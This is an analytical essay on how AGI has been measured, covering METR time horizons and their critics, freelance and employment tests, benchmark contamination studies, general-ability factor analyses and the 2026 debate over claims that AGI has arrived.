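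Zahavy's main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its only known failure was a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. A system that looks for the simplest summary of the observations would have had little reason to abandon Newton's theory. Einstein started from imagined physical situations. Zahavy therefore thinks AI will need models that can simulate the physical world, though he grants that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

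The argument shows convincingly that counting patterns and applying rules would not have produced Einstein's theory. It is less convincing about language models, because it has to assume that they can do nothing else. About seven months later, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra worked out the hidden rules of unfamiliar games from a few observations and wrote them down as compact logical models. Inferring rules in this way is abduction on a small scale. The Riemann proof doesn't settle the matter, because the axioms of mathematics were fixed in advance and the machine only had to derive the conclusion from them.

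There is no well-documented attempt at the test with a leading model, partly because too little historical text is available. In late 2025 researchers in Zurich and Cologne introduced Ranke-4B, a family of small language models trained only on historical documents, the earliest with a cutoff of 1913. They built the models to study how people of the time thought, not to discover physics. The training data came to about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly half a percent of what Meta used for LLaMa-3.1. Filling the gap with text written by a modern model would risk including Einstein's answer in the training data.

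## Tests based on real work and economic effects, 2023 to 2026

Proving the Riemann hypothesis would show that AI can solve a precisely stated problem, but most paid work is less clearly defined. Several people have therefore proposed judging AI by the jobs it can do or the money it can earn. These tests seem closer to the definition of transformative AI, which is about effects on society, but an AI could pass each of them without having such effects.

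### Jobs, a million dollars and a hundred billion

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson (2005) proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test." AI programs would pass it completely when they could do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Until then, the share of those jobs they could do acceptably would measure their progress.

The share depends on whether one counts job titles or workers. A program that mastered 50 rare occupations would raise a count of job titles more than one that could drive a truck anywhere, although truck driving employs far more people. A nearly perfect score would come close to meeting Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages. Even then, society could change little if the machines cost more than the workers or the law reserved the work for people, as it does for much of medicine.

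In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a test with a simpler score. An AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to find out what sells, design a product, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing, while people handled formalities such as opening a bank account. Suleyman called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence", which he placed between chatbots and AGI.

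An agent could pass by luck. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and 500 people tried with their own agents, about five would succeed, and the public would hear mainly about those five. An agent could also pass by doing competently what many online shopkeepers already do. As of late 2026, there is no well-documented run on Suleyman's terms. In a much smaller trial in 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model gave discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

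In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed by contract in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered because Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's newest technology when AGI arrived. It served a commercial purpose, but it doesn't work as a scientific criterion. Apple earned $112 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, mostly by selling phones, while a company with AGI might spend all its income on chips and never report a profit. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

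### How METR measures a time horizon

Profits depend on prices and competition as well as ability. METR, the evaluation group whose results had overtaken the expert panel's forecasts within weeks, instead measures work by how long it takes humans. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced this measure, called the time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays programmers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The easiest tasks take seconds. One that takes about eight hours involves speeding up a program for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it for graphics processors. METR then calculates the task's human time as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.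 If one person needed an hour and another needed four, the human time would be √(1 × 4), or two hours.

Next, METR runs the model six times on every task. A program scores the results automatically, and people check suspicious successes for cheating. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A better model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is 0 when p is 50 percent, so the 50 percent horizon is the t that makes the right side 0, which is 2^(α/β). For 80 percent, the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

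Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve predicts success on about 65 percent of one-hour tasks, 35 percent of four-hour tasks and 23 percent of eight-hour tasks. The model's 80 percent horizon is only about 24 minutes. Two people can therefore report very different horizons for the same model, depending on the success rate they choose.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

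### When the longest tasks became too easy

In 2025 Ziegler and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart of this trend became famous, and *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express says it is perhaps only a slight exaggeration that the chart is holding up the global stock market. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, and about 3 hours for GPT-5 on a newer set of tasks.

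METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so to locate it METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. If a model solved every task, the results would be equally consistent with a horizon of 40 hours or 400. The upper end of the interval therefore rises sharply when METR's benchmark saturates.

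METR had tried to prepare for this by adding longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In January, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number taking at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

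Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and the method normally uses several attempts. Many experienced programmers would also have to take a month off work to participate.

### The November 2026 update

METR went ahead with longer tasks in November but had to estimate how long people would need to complete them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that some model abilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months. At that rate, horizons grow eightfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the 2025 paper's rate.

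The update also included open-ended tasks that resemble parts of AI research, on which the models did poorly. In one, they had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

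A computer can check many programs as readily as it checks a proof, but it can't check whether a new test for AI systems will be useful. The results on long software tasks and on judgment tasks are therefore consistent, but a forecast based only on the software tasks would leave out the judgment results.

### What critics say about the chart

After the Mythos result, Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that the chart provides no information about reliable performance. Whether this matters depends on how people use the model. A programmer who can quickly check the output may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time, because the failures do little harm. A bank that lets the agent change its accounts without checking can't accept anything close to that failure rate.

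METR publishes 80 percent horizons, which have grown at a similar rate. It does not report a 99 percent horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. So Marcus is right that nobody has measured the reliability many businesses need. He also objected that the chart covers only software, and that an AI that can do many 16-hour programming tasks may still be unable to follow a new two-hour film.

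METR agrees with much of this. On its page about time horizons, it explains that the tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, and that a model's performance drops substantially when people judge its work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The human times probably overstate how long the work takes, because the people METR hires don't know the project beforehand. A programmer who already knows a company's code might finish a two-hour task much faster. METR therefore advises readers to compare the AI with a new employee or a freelancer.

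Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If the human times are off by the same proportion on every task, all the horizons are wrong, but the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. The trend would be wrong if METR had timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

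The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether tasks that take humans longer are always harder for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models in the data, and it predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately. On their curve, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

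The finding mostly affects how people should interpret the gains between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and o1, at 40. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to the straight line that METR assumed, so the finding doesn't explain away the more recent growth. The new, longer tasks could include another flat stretch that nobody has found yet.

### Time horizons inside AI companies

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how well coding agents had done on tasks from the company's own researchers. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

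Agents' success rates varied widely with the type of work: 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, people often had to correct work that looked finished.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data, and similar data from Google, with METR's trend. By Naam's figures, the 80 percent horizons were only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. For the same models, METR's trend implied horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

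Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was made. METR had not measured these models, so Naam inferred their time horizons from their scores on a broader index of benchmarks. Some real assignments may also be ones that nobody could complete, whereas METR usually requires that a person has completed the task. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold gap.

The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. At 50 percent, OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of roughly two to four hours, at least ten times the 12 minutes at 80 percent. In the example with METR's curve, the ratio was five. Agents at OpenAI apparently fail often even at short tasks, perhaps because they misunderstand what the researcher wants, but their failure rate rises more slowly as tasks get longer. A manager would see large gains in how much the agents can attempt but much smaller gains in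 how much they can do unchecked.

### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an AI's work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. They collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural drawings, video animation, games and data analysis. Evaluators compared each AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Other agents often delivered incomplete work or files that would not open.

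The projects took people a median of about 11.5 hours, but length alone can't explain such a low score. With the same β of 0.6, a model with GPT-5's original horizon would succeed on about 20 percent of METR's tasks of that length. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the kind of work, since an animation has to look right to a person, and a program can't test that the way it tests code.

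These scores are more than a year old, and later models are much stronger. In May 2026 Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20 percent on the index, and perhaps under 10. A high score would be hard to dismiss as a result on artificial problems, but it would still fall short of Nilsson's test, because the index leaves out physical jobs and work that depends on dealing with colleagues or clients over time.

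### Milestones for automated AI research

AI research matters more to forecasters than its share of employment suggests, because an AI that could do this work could help to build a better system, which could then build another. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere about how they expected this to happen (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

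Seventeen of the researchers described a similar path, in which AI would first make programmers faster, then handle parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally carry out whole cycles of research by itself. Four of the researchers suggested tracking this progress by the length of tasks AI could complete, from the one or two hours of software work that agents could manage then to research projects of 40 hours or more. People at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The interviewers invited 182 people and partly sought out those who had written about self-improving AI, so the sample doesn't represent the field.

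Whether models have reached the 40-hour milestone depends on the tasks and the success rate used. If Mythos had a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and horizons doubled every four months, the best models would have reached 40 hours around the middle of October, at least on tasks like METR's and at a 50% success rate. At OpenAI that same month, agents still failed about two-thirds of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. The OpenAI figure is closer to what the researchers were describing, since they spoke of research projects and of agents working without help.

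Another possible milestone is the point at which AI does research more cheaply than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon," the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI would achieve more. METR tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed.

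Six models then tried to improve on an advanced entry, each with up to $10,000 for computing and other costs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so AI was cheaper only for small improvements. The human cost is very uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model. Still, a horizon in the millions of dollars would be a clear sign that companies had a financial reason to let AI do most of their research.

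Companies may also measure directly how fast they are progressing. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tests roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because that evidence could help competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, has since said he expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. One skeptic replied that too much of the report was missing, and METR's own Ajeya Cotra called for much more and better evidence.

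The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had foreseen some of this secrecy. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The public could therefore learn of the most important milestone late, or only from a report with crucial pages redacted.

### Effects on software and on young workers

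Economic effects should appear first in programming, since programmers adopted AI early and agents are good at the work. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. But TechRadar points out that the increases in research activity OpenAI reported do not by themselves show that science is progressing faster.

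Faster coding does not necessarily produce an equal increase in finished software, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and deal with users. Suppose coding takes a third of the time needed to release a program, and AI makes it three times as fast. The total time falls to 2/3 + 1/9, or about 78 percent of what it was, which allows roughly 29 percent more releases.

Programmers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Those tools are now out of date, and METR had trouble repeating the experiment in 2026 because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that they find AI useful, but it also makes it harder to measure how much time AI saves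 them.

The evidence about jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses in the United States, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employee numbers. This would make sense if employers were hiring less but keeping their existing staff.

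Companies also hire fewer beginners when business is slow, whether or not they use AI. In 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so at least part of the decline must have another cause.

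## Why the benchmarks were overtaken

By late 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while its effects on employment were still small and disputed. Six explanations could account for this gap and for earlier ones like it, and several may be true of the same benchmark:

- The task had a solution that needed no general ability.
- Abilities that go together in people come apart in machines.
- Developers trained for the test, or its questions leaked into the training data.
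- General-purpose training raised many abilities at once, so machines reached separate signals together.
- The tests were sound, but people moved the goalposts once machines had passed.
- The ability arrived, but its effects on society take longer.

### Solutions that needed no general ability

If a task has a solution that works only for that task, the winning system should be able to do little else, and its builders should be able to explain that solution. Deep Blue fits this description because it won by search and could play only chess. Eugene Goostman also fits, since its persona excused its mistakes. So does RoBERTa, which matched people on the Winograd schemas but couldn't hold a conversation.

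The explanation works much less well for recent systems. The models that now pass conversation tests and prove theorems also write software and summarize documents. A general system can still solve a task with a method specific to that task, as OpenAI's 10,000 agents may have done with their exhaustive work on the Navier–Stokes problem. This makes the task a poor test of general ability, but it doesn't show that the system lacks that ability.

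### Abilities that come apart in machines

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general intelligence, which he called g. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores. An employer can therefore learn something about an applicant's reading from a mathematics test.

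A machine that does well on an IQ test can't be assumed to have other abilities, as a person might be. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that beat the human average on some IQ tests and could do nothing else.

If machines can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people, a system that is brilliant at one task should fail at some that almost anyone can do. For example, the technology that produced the Riemann proof still can't drive in all conditions. This also explains why some milestones arrived late, such as folding laundry, which the researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected long before success in the Putnam.

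This explanation can be made to fit almost any uneven record after the event, so to be useful it has to predict which abilities AI will gain before others. The best rule so far is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result. This fits mathematics and programming, but conversation and poetry less well. No program can check whether a poem is good, yet models learned to write convincing ones from the enormous number that people had already written.

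### Training for the test

Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, now called Goodhart's law, its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law can apply to an AI benchmark even if none of its questions leak. Suppose a model's score is

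s = a + t

where a is general ability and t is skill that helps only on this test. A developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. If a and t vary independently and follow bell curves, the average share of the winner's lead that comes from general ability is

Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(t))

where Var is the variance, or the square of the standard deviation. With standard deviations of 3 points for a and 4 for t, the share is 9/25, or 36 percent. A version that scores 10 points above the average would then be only about 3.6 points better in general ability. Leaked answers raise t directly, and so does practice on imitation puzzles of the kind that ARC Prize suspects.

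If a model scores well because it was trained on the test questions, its score should fall when researchers reword them. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the accuracy of 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. To check the method, they also tested models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. Those models scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording, after a correction for the difference that an uncontaminated model showed. Rewording hardly changed the public models' ranking. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no model moved more than three places.

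Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination mostly raises all models' scores together. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly even when its scores overstate their ability. A correct ranking helps customers choose between models, but most signals of AGI depend on reaching a certain score, such as 90 percent on Winograd schemas.

The method can't measure score inflation that the models share. The correction subtracts the difference found in Meta's Llama 2, so any memorization that Llama 2 had in common with the other models cancels out. The method also failed to detect models trained on the reworded questions, although newly written questions did. The 47 models are old, and none are reasoning models.

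More recent evidence is less reassuring. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test that forecasters had expected to last longer. Five could reproduce the wording of questions and answer options exactly or almost exactly, and they became less accurate when the wording changed. On science and technology questions, the models showed signs of memorization about 38 percentage points more often than a web search found copies of the questions.

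*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that base models, which have had only the first stage of training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. In a music task, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro listed four vocal ranges that are checked by a hidden test but are not in the instructions. This is strong evidence of a leak. It is also consistent with results from MaxxBench, a benchmark in which slight changes to the requirements or starting code of programming tasks greatly lowered scores.

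A drop in score alone doesn't prove memorization, because changing a test can also make it harder. Xiao and Cheng compared versions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, and found that rewording made it about 21 points harder even for models that hadn't been trained on the test. Some of MaxxBench's changes may also have made the tasks harder.

Research on saturation doesn't show how much training for the test matters either. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent of those more than five years old. That difference could be due to chance, and steady progress in general ability would also produce it. Keeping the questions private didn't seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

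They also found that tests with more questions were less saturated, which follows partly from their formula. It divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the expected random error, and converts the result R into an index:

saturation = exp(−R²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. If the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 88 percent, the index is 0.96 for a test with 400 questions and 0.66 for one with 40,000, because a longer test has a smaller random error. Longer tests separate models better, but this doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

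Training for the tests probably explains part of the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-2 and old examinations, but it can't explain the 2026 proofs, because those problems had no published answers.

### One kind of training, many abilities

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and David Cope's music program each needed builders who worked only on chess, Go or music. With language models, the same training improved performance on essays, exams and code. If this is why machines passed so many tests in a few years, models that score higher on one benchmark should tend to score higher on others.

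They do. Researchers measure this with factor analysis, which looks for a single number per model that predicts its scores on every benchmark. In the simplest case, where every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the share of the variation that one factor can capture is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The share would be 20 percent for five unrelated benchmarks and 90 percent for five with a correlation of 0.875. Krakauer found 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent, as well as two smaller factors. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports 66 percent.

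These shares are higher than those for people, but they do not necessarily mean that language models have more general intelligence, because a common factor can arise in other ways. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary would share a strong factor, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer models likewise tend to be better at everything, and all models learn from much the same text. Krakauer acknowledges both problems.

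Some analyses have found several abilities instead of one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that separated language modeling, comprehension and reasoning, and found that comprehension correlated only moderately with the other two.

Krakauer also thinks that the common factor weakened after reasoning models appeared. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on. But the later group contains only four models. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first factor of about 60 percent on average, so the change may mean very little.

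A strong common factor means that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others, but they can still reach human level in different abilities at different times. For example, models could improve steadily at both mathematics and office work, surpass the best people at one in 2026 and still be far behind at the other. The benchmarks in these studies also consist almost entirely of text, mathematics and code, so the common factor doesn't measure ability at physical tasks such as laundry.

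### Effects that take longer

If AI's social effects merely lag behind its abilities, they should appear first where people can adopt AI easily, then spread. Programming fits this pattern so far, and factory electrification shows that the effects can take decades to arrive. But a lag can't explain why Deep Blue's chess victory had so little effect on the economy, since the system had no wider ability for companies to adopt.

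In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus read the same economic evidence as a sign that the ability is missing. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This is a forecast based on what AI could do when Acemoglu made it, so it can't show what later models are unable to do.

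People who already use AI should gain little if it lacks the necessary ability, but if adoption is slow, they should gain a lot while everyone else gains nothing. The Remote Labor Index supported the missing-ability explanation in 2025, when agents failed on nearly all the freelance projects. In programming, slow adoption now seems the better explanation, given how much OpenAI's researchers would give up to keep their coding agents.

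Effects may also remain modest after any delay. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider it possible that AGI will be a "normal technology," no more important than the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt. They also describe a series of transformative changes instead of a single one. Anyone who explains small effects by a lag should therefore say how long the lag will last, because otherwise no evidence could count against the explanation.

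### The explanations in five cases

In this table, "strong" means that the facts of a case closely match what the explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Chess, 1997 | Winograd schemas, 2019 | Turing test, 2025 | ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special solution | Strong: search | Strong: predicting missing words | Partial: a persona and short chats | Weak: same model does much else | Weak so far: specialists are still studying the proof |
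| Abilities come apart | Strong: could only play chess | Strong: could not converse | Strong: fluent talk, uneven reasoning | Partial: games omit most abilities | Strong: far ahead of AI's physical skills |
| Training for the test | Partial: built to beat one champion | Partial: practice on similar problems | Partial: prompt chosen in trials | Possible: public format | Weak: no answer to leak |
| General-purpose training | None | Partial: language models | Strong | Strong | Strong |
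| Moved goalposts | Partial: some critics had given no reasons | Weak: doubts came first | Partial: experts had doubted it, the public less so | Weak: successor planned in advance | Too early to say |
| Delayed effects | Weak | Weak | Partial: chatbots still spreading | Too early to say | Too early to say |

Systems built for a single task passed the older benchmarks, while systems with general-purpose training passed the newer ones. Deep Blue's victory did not lead to broader advances because its method worked only for chess. People cite it to dismiss new results, but it is a poor guide to what will follow from a system that also writes software.

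### Did people move the goalposts?

The complaint that people move the goalposts is hard to test. It applies only to someone who accepted a criterion before a machine met it and dropped it afterward without a good reason. Douglas Hofstadter, who admitted his mistake about chess, and François Chollet, who announced his criterion in advance, do not fit that description.

The charge fits the general public better. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and that a demonstration might have terrified them. This thought experiment is plausible, but it doesn't show that the impression would have lasted. ELIZA also impressed people at first, and people from 1995 might revise their opinion of today's AI after a week of use.

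Standards can also seem to rise when nobody has changed their own standard. Suppose ten skeptics each name a different achievement, and each concedes as soon as AI reaches it. After seven achievements, only the three skeptics with the hardest criteria are left. Someone who follows what "the skeptics" say will hear the standard go up, although each skeptic was consistent.

Some people have instead made the definition of AGI less demanding. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant robust competence across a wide range of unfamiliar environments, and that recent definitions have reduced it to high benchmark scores or economically useful work. They add that this redefinition has often coincided with commercial incentives.

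### The case that AGI is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February, is the best-known argument that AI has reached human-level intelligence and that people are refusing to accept this. The four writers, from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, had worked on the question for a year at the University of California San Diego.

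The essay starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It then removes requirements that individual people don't meet, such as perfection or mastery of every field. People credit each other with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside each other's heads, and the essay argues that machines should be judged the same way.

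The university's Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next is expert performance, such as an Olympiad gold medal and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and thought it unfair to demand the third.

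They also answer a series of objections, several of which the philosophy site Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes or summarizes:

- Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories and biases.
- They need far more examples than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong one who took one year.
- They don't set their own goals, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.
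- They have no body, but Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence.

The comparison with the chess master is sound if intelligence means what someone can do now, but not if intelligence is the efficiency of learning, as Chollet defines it. The reply about falsehoods is weaker than it looks, because people can often tell which of their answers are unreliable. Experiments are needed to establish whether models can do this as well.

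Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, pointed out that the essay is inconsistent because it defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, then calls it "an anthropocentric bias" to require tasks that involve a body. Chen and colleagues could avoid this by limiting the definition to tasks done by thinking alone, but they would have to say so at the start. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticizes the essay for moving from general intelligence to AGI as if they were the same thing.

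The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging by behavior alone. He compared the essay's reasoning to identifying fruit in a grocery store. A glance is normally enough, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, humanlike answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a system built to produce them, because it might do so whether or not it is intelligent. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence from machines, but it applies less to a new proof, which a system can't produce just by imitating known ones.

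In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the statistical prediction of words already sufficiently explains a language model's behavior, and that establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism can't fully account for what the model does. But every machine works by some mechanism, so no machine could meet this standard. A complete account of the brain's cells would not show that people lack intelligence either.

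Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer a more testable version. They compared how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often matched, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models' confidence tended to stay high. Similar answers can therefore come from different processes, and the difference may matter in unfamiliar situations. Their claim that models only recombine known techniques in mathematics now looks less convincing. It concerned the Erdős problems, some of which had stayed open mainly because few people had tried them, whereas many people have worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

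In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is evidence against a consensus for the essay's conclusion, but it does not refute that conclusion. Its question was about a method rather than the abilities of existing systems, the answers depended heavily on each respondent's idea of AGI, and the survey came before most of the results now in dispute.

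### The claims of September 2026

The dispute intensified with the claims about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On September 6, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions," according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

Both men had a commercial interest, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make those claims false. Revell (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. TechRadar suspected in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* that Huang was trying to sell more of them.

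Forrester also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI, but he judged Astra by the ten harder tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. The accusation is only partly fair, because the ten tasks were older than Astra, so Marcus did not invent them to exclude it. But someone who has endorsed two standards should say which one counts before a system meets the easier one.

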